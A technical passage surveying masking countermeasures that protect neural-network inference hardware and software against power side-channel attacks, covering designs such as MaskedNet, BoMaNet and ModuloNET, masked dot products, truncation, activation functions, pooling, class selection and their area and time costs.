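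The reset is needed as well as the partner. Without it, a pair of outputs would draw switching current only when its value changed from one calculation to the next, so the power would still depend on the data. The reset makes every calculation cause one rise and one fall.

In each adder of the tree, the sign bit of the result is the exclusive-or of the two input signs and the carry from the bits below. The designers rewrote this formula using only NAND gates (AND gates with an inverted output) and replaced each gate with a balanced pair. They also replaced the registers that hold the sign. The other bits go through an ordinary adder.

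The balance depends on how closely the two halves of each pair match physically. An output that drives a slightly longer wire has a larger capacitance and draws more current when it rises. To measure the remaining difference, the researchers sorted 100,000 traces into two groups by the actual value of the sign bit and compared the groups' average power. After about 40,000 traces, they could distinguish the groups with 99.99% confidence.

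An attacker would need more traces than this, because they don't know the masks and can only predict how likely the sign is to be negative. If the pixels are random, this prediction explains a third of the sign's variance, so the attacker would need roughly three times as many traces, or about 120,000, which is still few enough to collect. The design's activation function was a weaker point than the sign bit, since a second-order attack on it needed far fewer traces.

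Balancing only the top bit also seems insufficient in the hidden layers. The bit below the sign, which the ordinary part of the adder handles, is 1 in three cases out of four when a pair of activations adds up to −2, but in only one out of four when the pair adds up to 0 or 2.

### Adding one bit at a time

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020), the same group's next design, stores every number as Boolean rather than arithmetic shares and breaks each addition down into operations on single bits. Each bit, including the sign, has its own random mask bit, so the sign's shares are as uniform as those of any other bit and the sign needs no special treatment.

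An adder works through two numbers from the lowest bit upwards. At each position it takes one bit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the position below, and computes

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

The circuit can compute the sum bit on each share separately, because exclusive-or is linear for Boolean shares. Suppose a = 1 has the shares 0 and 1, b = 1 has the shares 1 and 0, and c = 0 has the shares 1 and 1. The first shares give 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and the second give 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. The sum bit is therefore 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, which is correct for 1 + 1 + 0. The carry should be 1, and computing it takes three masked AND gates.

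BoMaNet's masked AND gates have registers between their steps to limit glitches, so each bit position in an addition takes five clock cycles. Each position must wait for the carry from the one below it, so a 20-bit addition takes 100 cycles. This is a serious problem for a running sum because the chip can't add the next product until it has the previous result. With one more cycle to store the sum, a neuron with 784 inputs would take 784 × 101 = 79,184 cycles instead of about 784.

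The solution is to work on 101 neurons at once. The adder has 100 stages, and a new addition can enter every cycle as long as it doesn't depend on one still in progress. The chip starts an addition for each neuron in turn, and by the time it returns to the first, that neuron's sum is ready. This requires storage for 101 running sums and works best when the number of neurons is a multiple of 101, so the designers gave each hidden layer 1,010 neurons. The output layer has only ten, so the adder is idle much of the time there.

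A year later, the group shortened the wait with a different adder. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, describe a masked version of the Kogge-Stone adder, which computes the carries in parallel. For each position, it works out whether the two bits generate a carry by themselves (g = ab) or pass on a carry that arrives from below (p = a ⊕ b). It then combines neighbouring positions into groups:

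G = g₁ ⊕ p₁g₀

P = p₁p₀

A pair of adjacent bit positions generates a carry if the upper position does, or if the lower position does and the upper one passes it on. The pair passes on a carry only if both positions do. The next stage combines two pairs into a group of four in the same way, so five stages are enough for 20 bits. Each combination takes two masked AND gates. The masked adder finishes in 31 cycles instead of 100, and the chip has to interleave only 32 neurons.

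The researchers also tried replacing the masked AND gates with small masked lookup tables. The adder then needed fewer resources, but a first-order leak became significant after about 270,000 measurements. A lookup table on an FPGA is itself a small circuit, and Dubey and colleagues warn in their ModuloNET study that glitches inside such tables can eventually reveal the secret.

BoMaNet still relies on lookup tables at one sensitive point, the multiplication of pixels by weights in the first layer. Each weight selects either the pixel or its negative. For each of the nine bits, a table takes the corresponding bits of the pixel and its negative, along with the weight and a fresh random bit, and outputs the selected bit in masked form. Neither the pixel nor the weight is split into shares before this step. Dubey and colleagues assume that each lookup happens in one indivisible step, so that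 the unmasked product never appears on a wire, but they don't prove this for the physical chip.

### Networks that wrap around

In ModuloNET, Dubey and colleagues returned to arithmetic shares and changed the network instead of the masking. The network computes all its sums modulo K, where K is 2¹⁵ (32,768). Each mask is a uniformly random 15-bit number, so both shares are uniform for every pixel. They stay uniform when multiplied by −1, because the negative of a uniform number modulo K is also uniform. The top bit of each share is therefore 1 exactly half the time whether the weight is 1 or −1, which removes the leak from MaskedNet's sign bit.

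An ordinary binarised network wouldn't work with these sums because it depends on negative numbers. Modulo K, a sum of −5 becomes 32,763. The usual activation function outputs +1 for any sum that isn't negative, so every neuron would output +1. ModuloNET instead outputs +1 if the sum is below K/2 and −1 otherwise.

The next obstacle is batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's sum y to make training smoother. It computes ψy + φ, where ψ and φ are fractions specific to each neuron, and modular integers can't represent these directly. But a binarised network uses only the sign of the result. If ψ is positive, then ψy + φ ≥ 0 exactly when y + φ/ψ ≥ 0. So the designers force ψ to be positive during training, then add φ/ψ to the neuron's bias and round the result to an integer. For example, if ψ is 0.5 and φ is −3, the output changes sign at y = 6, and adding −6 to the bias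 has the same effect.

The final layer also needs a new rule for choosing the class. Suppose three classes have the scores 120, −30 and −500. Modulo K, the last two become 32,738 and 32,268, so picking the largest number would select the wrong class. ModuloNET instead picks the largest number below K/2, which here is 120. If all the scores are negative, it picks the largest number, because it represents the score closest to zero.

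The modulus K has to be large enough that sums rarely cross K/2 in either direction, because the network mistakes the sign of any sum that does. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 35.86% with K = 2¹³, 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵. Larger values of K did not reduce it further.

The designers chose K from the data, so it doesn't cover every possible input. The first layer adds 784 pixels, which they convert to numbers from −128 to 127, so the sum could in theory reach about 100,000. Ruling out wrap-around there would require a modulus of 2¹⁸. They note that a modulus that suits the training data may fail on inputs that differ too much from it. An unusual image could then be misclassified, though this wouldn't weaken the masking.

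The accuracy losses were small:

| Network and task | Ordinary binarised network | ModuloNET |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 99.04% | 98.77% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 88.60% | 87.83% |

The rounded biases, the restriction on ψ and chance differences between training runs are more likely explanations for the lost accuracy on the digits than wrap-around. Raising K to 2¹⁶ or 2¹⁷ didn't recover the accuracy, so wrap-around probably isn't the cause.

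Comparing a sum with K/2 is the same as reading its sign bit in two's complement. Masks as wide as the register, together with additions that wrap around, therefore remove the leak without requiring a new kind of network. A designer can use them without changing the training, as Athanasiou and colleagues did.

### A dot product with one random number

Athanasiou and colleagues trained ordinary networks, then converted their parameters to fixed-point numbers stored as 32-bit integers. A processor's 32-bit addition and multiplication already work modulo 2³², so the converted numbers belong to a finite set from which shares can be drawn uniformly. The software represents negative numbers in two's complement, which makes them elements of the same set, so it masks them in the same way as positive ones.

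The weighted sum is a dot product, meaning that it multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds the results. In these networks, both lists have shares. If the k-th input has the shares aₖ and a′ₖ and the k-th weight has the shares wₖ and w′ₖ, the procedure is:

1. Draw one random number r, and set c₀ = −r and c₁ = r.
2. For each k, add the cross terms aₖw′ₖ and a′ₖwₖ to c₀, one after the other.
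3. For each k, add the remaining products aₖwₖ and a′ₖw′ₖ to c₁ in the same way.
4. Return c₀ and c₁ as the shares of the result.

Take the same neuron as before, with arithmetic modulo 256. The inputs keep their shares, 106 and 200 for the input 50, and 199 and 77 for the input 20. Let the weight 3 have the shares 129 and 130, let −2 have the shares 164 and 90, and let r be 30:

| | c₀ | c₁ | c₀ + c₁ modulo 256 |
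|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 226 | 30 | 0 |
| After adding 50 × 3 | 126 | 24 | 150 |
| After adding 20 × (−2) | 200 | 166 | 110 |

As in a masked AND gate, the sum has to start from r and then add the cross terms, so that every running total contains r and is therefore uniform.

One random number, r, is enough for a list of any length. Masking each multiplication separately would require a fresh random number each time, so a neuron with 784 inputs would need 784 of them. Athanasiou and colleagues proved that their version satisfies strong non-interference against an attacker who reads a single value. That value is either a product of one input share and one weight share, which reveals nothing about either secret, or a running total that r makes uniformly random.

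An attacker who could combine two running totals would have more success, because subtracting one from the other removes r. This is a second-order attack because it uses two separate values, and the proof doesn't cover it. But a chip might combine the totals by accident. If c₀ stays in one memory location and the program overwrites it only after adding both cross terms, the lowest bit changes exactly when the cross terms add up to an odd number. This never happens when the input and the weight are both even, but it happens half the time otherwise, so the Hamming distance leaks information about the weight. Adding and storing the cross terms one at a time avoids this particular leak. Athanasiou and colleagues treat leaks from such transitions as a separate question that depends on the processor.

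### Truncating the result

Multiplying fixed-point numbers creates extra fractional bits. With six fractional bits, the software stores 1.5 as 96 and 2.25 as 144. The product of these integers is 13,824, which represents 3.375 with twelve fractional bits. Truncating the last six bits gives 216, which represents 3.375 in the original format. Without this truncation, the numbers would need more fractional bits after every layer. Athanasiou and colleagues truncate once per neuron, after the complete dot product, because truncating every product separately would lose more precision.

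Truncation is difficult on shares because their sum can wrap around. In the example above, the shares 200 and 166 add up to 366, which wraps around to 110 after subtracting 256. Dropping the last two bits of 110 divides it by 4 and rounds down, giving 27. Dropping the last two bits of each share instead gives 50 and 41, which add up to 91. This result is too large because it still includes the excess 256, divided by 4.

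The researchers adapted a solution from secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on shared data without revealing it to one another. The chip treats the second share as a negative number, so 166 becomes −90, which is the same modulo 256. Dividing 90 by 4 and rounding down gives 22, so the new second share is −22, or 234. Adding the first share, which is still 50, gives 284, or 28 modulo 256.

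The result is 28 instead of 27 because the chip rounds each share separately. An error of one in the last bit is normal for this method and usually harmless. At the end, the chip refreshes the two shares with a random number.

Occasionally, the result is completely wrong. For example, 110 could also be split into the shares 54 and 56. The chip would then divide 54 by 4 to get 13, and treat 56 as −200 and divide it by 4 to get −50. These add up to −37 instead of 27. The method fails here because 54 − 200 is −146, which represents 110 only after wrapping around.

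For a number x and a modulus L, the probability of such a failure is about |x|/L. In the 8-bit example, this is 110/256, or 43%, which would make the method useless. The method becomes practical when the modulus is much larger than the numbers. If |x| is at most 2ᵗ and the modulus is 2ⁿ, the theorem the researchers use limits the probability to 2ᵗ⁺¹⁻ⁿ. They chose n = 32 and t = 16, so the limit is 2⁻¹⁵, or about one failure in 33,000 truncations.

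This limit applies to each neuron, not to each inference. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs performs 1,010 truncations, so up to 3% of its inferences could include a failure. The typical rate should be lower because most sums are well below the maximum.

With 32-bit numbers and six fractional bits, a failure shifts the result by about a million, and the effect depends on the sign of the sum. A positive sum becomes a large negative number, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network loses the output of one neuron. A negative sum becomes a large positive number, which passes through ReLU and could easily determine the final classification.

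Masking hardly changed accuracy. Across nine networks for handwritten digits, the masked versions scored between 0.33 percentage points lower and 0.19 points higher than the unmasked fixed-point versions. The larger of the two convolutional networks lost the most accuracy. It also performs the most truncations, because it needs one at every position in the image, but the researchers found no clear pattern across architectures.

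The value of t also limits the range of the weighted sums. Before truncation, a sum has twelve fractional bits, so a limit of 2¹⁶ on the stored integer corresponds to a value of only 16. Larger sums may still work, but the probability of failure grows in proportion to their size. The researchers chose t and the number of fractional bits by measuring accuracy on one digit classifier. A network with larger sums might need different settings or wider integers.

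### Why floating-point numbers resist masking

Athanasiou and colleagues avoid floating-point numbers because masking them loses precision and their arithmetic is complicated. Suppose the chip masks the weight 0.1 by subtracting 1,000,000. Near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the chip stores the result as −999,999.875. Adding the mask back gives 0.125, an error of 25%.

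A smaller mask would preserve the weight but hide it badly. If the mask lies between −1 and 1, subtracting it from a weight of 0.1 gives a number between −0.9 and 1.1. An attacker who saw a masked value of 1.05 could then infer that the weight is at least 0.05. Widening the range hides the weight better but causes more rounding, so no range solves both problems.

Rounding also interferes with the weighted sum. Arithmetic masking relies on the shares adding up to the same total in any order. Floating-point addition doesn't guarantee this, because it rounds after each step. The two share sums would therefore accumulate different rounding errors, which could be large compared with the true sum.

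A designer could instead split the 32 bits of a floating-point number into Boolean shares. This causes no rounding and hides every bit completely, but it makes arithmetic difficult. To add two floating-point numbers, a chip compares their exponents, shifts one fraction by the difference, adds the fractions, shifts the result back into the standard format and rounds it. The size of each shift depends on the secret numbers, so the circuit would have to perform the comparisons and shifts on shares as well. BoMaNet needs three masked AND gates per bit for integer addition, which would be only one of these steps.

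## Masking activation functions, pooling and the final decision

A masked weighted sum ends as two shares, and the activation function has to find out whether their total is positive or negative without adding them. Reading the sign of each share separately doesn't work. Suppose the chip calculates modulo 16, so that the numbers from 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1, and the sum 5 has the shares 14 and 7:

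| | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| First share | 14 | 1110 |
| Second share | 7 | 0111 |
| Sum modulo 16 | 5 | 0101 |

The top bit of a number gives its sign, but it cannot be computed from the top bits of the shares alone. In a four-bit example where the shares' top bits are 1 and 0, their exclusive-or is 1, which would make the sum negative. The correct top bit is 0 because the three lower positions produce a carry, which depends on every lower bit of both shares. Max pooling and the final choice of a class have the same problem, since comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference.

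The type of sharing determines which operations are hard to mask. In the all-Boolean design that Dubey and colleagues developed from BoMaNet, every bit of the sum already has its own two shares, so the activation function only has to invert one share of the top bit. Addition is the hard part of that design. With arithmetic shares, addition is easy but finding the sign is hard.

### Passing a masked carry from bit to bit

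MaskedNet finds the sign with a chain of 19 lookup tables, one for each bit of the sum. The first table takes the lowest bit of each share and a fresh random bit r, and outputs r and carry ⊕ r, which are two Boolean shares of the carry. Each later table takes five bits: the next bit of each share, the masked carry, its mask and a new random bit. It outputs the next carry, masked with the new random bit. The last table outputs the activation, which is 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one.

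For the shares 14 and 7, four tables are enough:

| Position | Bits of the shares | True result | Random bit | Masked result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0, 1 | Carry 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 1 | Carry 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1, 1 | Carry 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top | 1, 0 | Activation 1 | 1 | 0 |

The activation leaves the chain as the shares 1 and 0. (The abstract of the MaskedNet paper calls this a masked rectified linear unit, but the circuit computes the binary sign function.)

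A register after each table limits glitches, but each activation then takes 19 cycles to compute. Dubey and colleagues store all 19 bits at the start and feed each table its bits when the computation reaches it. A new sum can therefore enter the chain every cycle, so the chain still produces one activation per cycle.

The weak point is that each table receives two share bits, the masked carry and the carry's mask, and the exclusive-or of these four inputs is one bit of the unmasked sum. The table never outputs that bit, but a glitch-extended probe on the output would reveal all four inputs. The protection therefore depends on the table switching in one indivisible step. In their ModuloNET study, Dubey and colleagues judged the chain suitable only for applications with low security requirements.

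ModuloNET builds the activation function from domain-oriented AND gates instead. The carry from the lowest position is the AND of the lowest bits of the two shares, so an ordinary gate would combine the shares. To avoid this, the circuit splits each share again by giving every bit of 14 and every bit of 7 its own fresh Boolean mask, and then treats 14 and 7 as two separate secrets.

The circuit then computes the carries in parallel, using the generate and propagate bits of a Kogge-Stone adder. It needs only the top bit of the sum, so it leaves out the parts of the adder that produce the other bits. In a 15-bit sum, the carry into the top position comes from the 14 lower positions, which four stages can combine. Finally, the circuit inverts one share of the top bit, because ModuloNET treats sums below K/2 as positive.

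### ReLU by conversion

A binarised network needs only the sign, but ReLU has to return the sum itself when it is positive. Athanasiou and colleagues write it as a product:

ReLU(x) = s · x

Here s is 0 if x is negative and 1 otherwise. The masked version has five steps:

1. Convert the arithmetic shares of x to Boolean shares.
2. Take the top bit of each Boolean share. These two bits are shares of the sign.
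3. Invert one of them, which gives Boolean shares of s.
4. Convert s to arithmetic shares.
5. Multiply s by x with a masked multiplication.

The product needs no truncation because s is a whole number.

Athanasiou and colleagues use conversions that Goubin designed for cryptographic software. The circuit in ModuloNET, which comes from Golić, is easier to follow by hand. It keeps the arithmetic share r as one of the Boolean shares and computes the other, x′ = x ⊕ r, from A = x − r. The lowest bit of x′ is the lowest bit of A. The circuit then works upwards:

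x′ᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ₊₁ ⊕ rᵢ if x′ᵢ is 1

x′ᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ₊₁ ⊕ Aᵢ if x′ᵢ is 0

In both cases, the last term is the carry out of position i when A and r are added. This carry is the majority of Aᵢ, rᵢ and the incoming carry. The bit x′ᵢ shows whether Aᵢ differs from the incoming carry. If the two are equal, they form the majority, so the new carry is Aᵢ. If they differ, the new carry is rᵢ. The circuit can therefore compute each carry without computing any bit of x.

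With A = 14 and r = 7, the conversion goes as follows:

| Position | Bit of A | Bit of r | Carry coming in | Bit of x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A₀ = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | r₁ = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A₂ = 1 | 0 |

The new share is 0010, or 2, and 2 ⊕ 7 = 5. The top bits of 2 and 7 are both 0, so the number is positive. Inverting one of these bits gives 1 and 0, which are Boolean shares of s = 1.

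The one-bit value s must then be converted back to arithmetic shares, which need the full width. ModuloNET puts the same random bits in front of both Boolean shares of s, and these bits cancel in the exclusive-or. With the random bits 101, for example, the shares 1 and 0 become 1011 and 1010, or 11 and 10 in decimal. The circuit keeps 10 as one arithmetic share and computes 7 as the other, because 10 + 7 equals 1 modulo 16.

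This calculation also goes from the lowest bit upwards and uses one bit to choose between two terms. That bit must again come from the Boolean share. The ModuloNET study says that the first set of formulas also works in this direction once the two kinds of share swap places, but as printed, the formulas give 15 instead of 7 in this example, which would turn the activation 1 into 9. The mistake may be only in the text, but anyone rebuilding the circuit from the equations would encounter it.

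The final step multiplies s, with the shares 7 and 10, by x, with the shares 14 and 7. With the random number 3, the result modulo 16 is

z₀ = −3 + 7 · 7 + 10 · 14 = 10

z₁ = 3 + 7 · 14 + 10 · 7 = 11

These add up to 21, or 5. For a negative sum, s would be 0 and the two results would add up to 0. The chip performs the same operations in both cases, so their sequence doesn't reveal which neurons are active.

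The multiplication is safe only if the shares of s are independent of the shares of x, even though s is computed from x. In the example, the mask 7 was both an arithmetic share of x and a Boolean share during the conversion. Athanasiou and colleagues remove such dependence by using two fresh random numbers in each conversion. Each ReLU therefore uses five random numbers: four for its two conversions and one for the multiplication.

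In hardware, glitches can make the conversion leak, because each step handles rᵢ and x′ᵢ together and their exclusive-or is a bit of x. Dubey and colleagues therefore prove their converters secure only against ordinary probes, while their proofs for the activation function and the comparator also cover glitches. They note that a designer could substitute glitch-resistant converters. Shahmirzadi and Hutter, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, describe first- and second-order circuits that convert Boolean shares back to arithmetic ones without a masked adder. The first-order circuit takes one clock cycle.

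### Pooling

Average pooling, which takes the mean of a group of neighbouring activations, is nearly free, because the chip can add up each share separately and only the division needs a masked truncation. Max pooling requires comparisons. Athanasiou and colleagues compute the larger of two numbers as

max(x, y) = s · x + (1 − s) · y

where s is 1 if x − y is not negative. The chip subtracts the shares of y from the shares of x and extracts the sign as it does for ReLU. It converts both s and 1 − s to arithmetic shares, and two masked multiplications then select the larger number.

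To find the largest of four activations, the chip compares the first two, then the larger of those with the third, then the larger of that pair with the fourth. If the activations are 50, 20, 70 and 10, it holds 50 after the first comparison and 70 after the second and third, always in shares. Each comparison uses nine random numbers, so the three comparisons use 27.

Comparing two numbers by subtraction is reliable only if the difference fits the number format. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 100 − (−100) overflows from 200 to −56, so the chip would select −100 as the larger number. Applying ReLU before pooling prevents this, because the difference between two non-negative numbers always fits. If the integers are wide enough to avoid overflow, pooling first gives the same final result with one ReLU for each group instead of four.

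Pooling is simpler in a binarised network, where the largest activation is +1 if any activation in the group is +1. With −1 stored as 0, taking the maximum is a logical OR, which a masked AND gate can compute if the circuit inverts the gate's inputs and output. ModuloNET pools after the activation function, so the activations are already Boolean shares and need no conversion.

The masked gate contains a register, so its result is ready only after two cycles. The circuit must combine that result with the next activation, and waiting for it each time would have halved the speed of pooling. Dubey and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two groups, with a separate register for each. BoMaNet similarly processes other neurons while it waits for its adder.

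### Choosing the class

The device may reveal the winning class, but the scores behind it depend on the secret weights and can also leak information about the training data, as Sanjaya and Mishra's membership inference attack showed. Attackers may also target this stage to change the answer. In *Shuffled-ArgMax*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who uses side-channel measurements to guide a voltage fault and force a wrong class of their choice.

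To compare two masked scores, MaskedNet rearranges the inequality. Let the score a have the shares a₁ and a₂, and b the shares b₁ and b₂. The first class wins if

a₁ + a₂ ≥ b₁ + b₂

Computing either side would expose a score. But the inequality is equivalent to

(a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) ≥ 0

The difference between two class scores, a − b, can be written as (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁), where each bracket contains one share of each score. The circuit again has to find whether two numbers have a positive or negative total, so it can send the two brackets through the same chain of lookup tables as the activation function. For example, let a = 120 have the shares 45 and 75, and b = −30 the shares 20 and −50. The brackets are 45 − (−50) = 95 and 75 − 20 = 55. Their total is positive, so the first class has the higher score.

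The rearrangement assumes that the two scores have independent masks. If both used the same mask m, with a₁ = m and b₂ = b − m, the first bracket would be 2m − b. Since 2m is always even, the lowest bit of the result would show whether b is odd.

With more than two classes, the chip also has to carry the winning score into the next comparison without revealing which score won. The all-Boolean design does this with a masked subtractor and a masked multiplexer, a circuit that outputs one of two values depending on a selection bit. Both values and the selection bit are split into shares, so the subtraction can control the choice without exposing it.

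ModuloNET works on Boolean shares here too, because the remaining operations act on individual bits. It converts every score to Boolean shares, stores them in memory, then passes them through three masked circuits.

The thresholder sets negative scores to zero. It combines each of the lower 14 bits with the inverted top bit in a masked AND gate, and sets the top bit to a fresh sharing of 0. A score of 120 has a top bit of 0, so it passes through unchanged. A score of −30, stored as 32,738, has a top bit of 1, so it becomes zero.

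The comparator looks for the highest position in which two numbers a and b differ. For each position i it computes two bits:

- Eᵢ is 1 if aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ is 0.
- Pᵢ is 1 if aᵢ and bᵢ are equal.

For three-bit numbers, a is larger if

E₂ or (P₂ and E₁) or (P₂ and P₁ and E₀)

is true. Take 6 and 5, or 110 and 101. Both have a 1 at the top, so E₂ is 0 and P₂ is 1. At the next position 6 has a 1 and 5 has a 0, so E₁ is 1. The middle term is therefore true, and 6 is larger. For 15-bit numbers the terms become long, so the circuit evaluates parts of them in parallel and combines the parts in a tree. Every AND gate in it is a masked gate with registers at its outputs.

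The multiplexer then keeps either the new score or the previous best, and updates the masked class number in the same way. The scores go through this process twice, first with the thresholder and then without it. The second result counts only if all the scores were negative.

One pass would apparently have been enough, because inverting the top bit of each score adds K/2 modulo K, which puts negative and positive scores in ascending order. The scores 120, −30 and −500 would become 16,504, 16,354 and 15,884, and the comparator could rank them directly. On Boolean shares, the inversion needs one inverter per score.

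### Sign tables and lost accuracy

Lookup tables work differently in software than on an FPGA, because a program can prepare them for a particular mask before the secret data arrives. Suppose four bits of a sum have the mask 7. The program fills a table with 16 entries, one for each possible value of the other share. Each entry holds the carry from adding 7 to that value, combined with a random bit. If the other share is 14, the program reads entry 14 and gets the carry in masked form, so it never calculates the carry from the two shares while handling the secret. For longer numbers, the program can repeat this for each group of four bits, as long as each table also allows for the carry from the group below.

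In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) use lookup tables to extract the sign bit in a masked binarised network. They use the same extraction for the activation function and the choice of class, and report that their program is faster than the earlier masked software of Athanasiou and colleagues. They also systematically examine the masking gadgets and remove flawed ones that reduced accuracy from their network.

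The most likely cause is truncation, which introduces rounding errors and occasionally fails completely. Fixed-point networks are subject to these problems unless they use a more resource-intensive method. Binarised networks can avoid them because multiplying an integer by −1 or +1 creates no extra fractional bits to truncate.

The test code released with *ARMOR* checks the result on a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs. For 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the expected loss from masking is zero in the hidden layer, output layer and final output. The masked network mislabels 1,097 images, an accuracy of 89.03%, but these errors come from the network itself, not the masking. ModuloNET was more accurate on the same kind of images, but it had four layers of 4,096 neurons.

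Computing the sign exactly matters more than the small average accuracy losses of earlier designs might suggest, because a manufacturer could not easily predict which images a failed truncation would affect. The failures depend on the random shares. Without gadgets that can fail this way, the same image always gets the same label.

### What a transformer would need

Masked designs so far cover networks built from weighted sums, sign functions or ReLU, and max pooling. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues describes masking for multiply-accumulate units and for feed-forward networks with fixed-point numbers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use three further operations, and no masked version of any of them against power analysis appears to have been published by December 2026:

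| Operation | What it computes | What makes it hard to mask |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | e^xᵢ divided by the sum of e^xⱼ over all j | Exponentials and a division |
| GELU | x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x | A smooth curve instead of a sign test |
| Layer normalisation | Each activation minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | A square root and a division |

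None of these functions can be computed on each share separately. This includes the exponential, even though e^(x₀ + x₁) equals e^x₀ · e^x₁. Shares are spread over the whole range of the modulus, so with 32-bit numbers and six fractional bits, a share can represent a value in the tens of millions. The exponential of that is far too large for any ordinary number format. The formula also ignores the wrap-around that makes the shares add up to x.

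A network's final softmax can often be left out, since it doesn't change which score is largest. The softmaxes inside a transformer's attention layers can't be, because later layers use their exact outputs. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations. MaskedNet and ModuloNET multiply shared inputs by unshared weights, so their method doesn't extend to this step. The masked dot product of Athanasiou and colleagues can be used here because it accepts shares for both inputs.

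The closest existing work comes from secure multi-party computation, which also supplied the truncation method. In *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, a client and a server hold shares of a transformer's activations, including the softmax output, and the method combines this with calculations on encrypted data. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) lists many related protocols, some of which replace softmax with an approximation or convert the whole network to polynomials. Polynomials suit arithmetic shares because they consist of additions and multiplications.

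A chip designer could reuse these approximations but not the security arguments. In *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), the two parties run on separate computers, and each normally sees only its own shares. On a single chip, the circuits that process both shares draw current from the same supply, and a glitch or an overwritten register can combine the shares. Each reused operation would need a new security proof at the level of gates or processor instructions, and a transformer would use it many times in each inference.

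*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) addresses timing rather than power. It presents versions of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish that all take 108 cycles on an ARM Cortex-M4, whatever the input. Its "masking-based selection" seems to mean choosing a result with bit patterns, not splitting it into random shares. The method approximates the smooth functions with a ratio of two polynomials, which could still be a useful starting point for a masked GELU. The polynomials would need only masked additions, multiplications and truncations, which already exist, but the division would need a new gadget.

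## What masked networks cost in area, time, energy and random numbers

A masked network computes on every share, so it does at least twice the arithmetic of an unmasked one. It also needs masked gadgets and a supply of random numbers. The table below compares nine complete systems, three of them not yet discussed. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues added a masked circuit to a small programmable processor (*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, 2023). Dubey and Aysu turned that design into a chip at North Carolina State University (*A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, 2023). A chip from MIT uses threshold implementations instead (*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*).

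All nine aim for first-order protection. In the table, 784-512-10 means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 neurons and ten outputs. Designers measure the area of an FPGA circuit in lookup tables, which perform the logic, and flip-flops, which each store one bit.

| Design | Year | Platform | Network | Split into shares | Cost relative to no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2020 | FPGA | Binarised, 784-1024-1024-1024-10 | Inputs, activations | 2.7× lookup tables, 1.8× flip-flops, 2.3× cycles |
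| BoMaNet | 2020 | FPGA | Binarised, 784-1010-1010-1010-10 | Inputs, activations | 5.4× lookup tables, 6.8× flip-flops, 3% more cycles |
| BoMaNet with Kogge-Stone adder | 2021 | FPGA | Binarised, 784-1023-1023-1023-10 | Inputs, activations | 4.8× lookup tables, 6.7× flip-flops, 3% more cycles |
| ModuloNET | 2022 | FPGA | Binarised, 784-1024-1024-1024-10 | Inputs, activations | 3.1× lookup tables, 4.5× flip-flops, 0.03% more cycles |
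| Software of Athanasiou and colleagues | 2022 | Desktop processor, microcontroller | Fixed-point, up to 784-1000-10, and two convolutional networks | Inputs, activations, weights | 5.4–5.6× cycles (convolutional: 2.4–3.4×), 2× memory |
| MIT chip | 2022 | 28-nanometre chip | Not specified | Inputs, intermediate values | 64% more area, 5.5× energy |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 2023 | FPGA | Binarised, 64-64-64-10 | Inputs, activations | 2.0× cycles |
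| North Carolina State chip | 2023 | 130-nanometre chip | Binarised | Inputs, activations | No measurements published with the design |
| ARMOR | 2026 | Desktop processor | Binarised, 784-512-10 | Sums, activations | 42% faster than the software of Athanasiou and colleagues |

### Area or time

Masking doubles the additions in a weighted sum. MaskedNet processes the two shares one after the other, which raises the time for one image from 3,192 to 7,248 cycles. ModuloNET has a second adder, so one inference takes 2,914,134 cycles instead of 2,913,294.

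The second adder takes only five to ten lookup tables. Most of the extra area comes from the nonlinear operations. MaskedNet grew from 20,296 to 55,508 lookup tables, mainly because of the masked activation function and the conversion from Boolean to arithmetic shares. It also needs more storage because it buffers random numbers at the start, keeps the results of one pass until the other has finished, and stores two bits for every activation.

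(The abstract of the MaskedNet paper gives the increase as 2.8 times for latency and 2.3 times for area. According to the results table, the cycles rose 2.3 times and the lookup tables 2.7 times, so the abstract appears to have swapped the two.)

### Storage for unfinished sums

In BoMaNet, the masked adder accounts for only 12% of the added lookup tables. About two thirds are in the circuitry that lets the chip work on 101 neurons at once while the slow adder finishes. The 101 running sums, each stored as two 20-bit shares, take up 4,040 bits, which matches the number of flip-flops Dubey and colleagues report for this part of the design.

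A faster adder has fewer sums waiting. When Dubey and colleagues switched to the Kogge-Stone adder, the storage shrank by two thirds, but the adder and the random-number generators grew:

| Lookup tables for | Original adder | Kogge-Stone adder |
|---|---|---|
| Adder | 929 | 1,572 |
| Random-number generators | 1,188 | 3,112 |
| Storage for unfinished sums | 5,486 | 1,792 |

The random number generators now use twice as much logic as the adder, because the Kogge-Stone design contains more masked AND gates and each needs fresh random bits. This offset more than half of the saving from the smaller storage.

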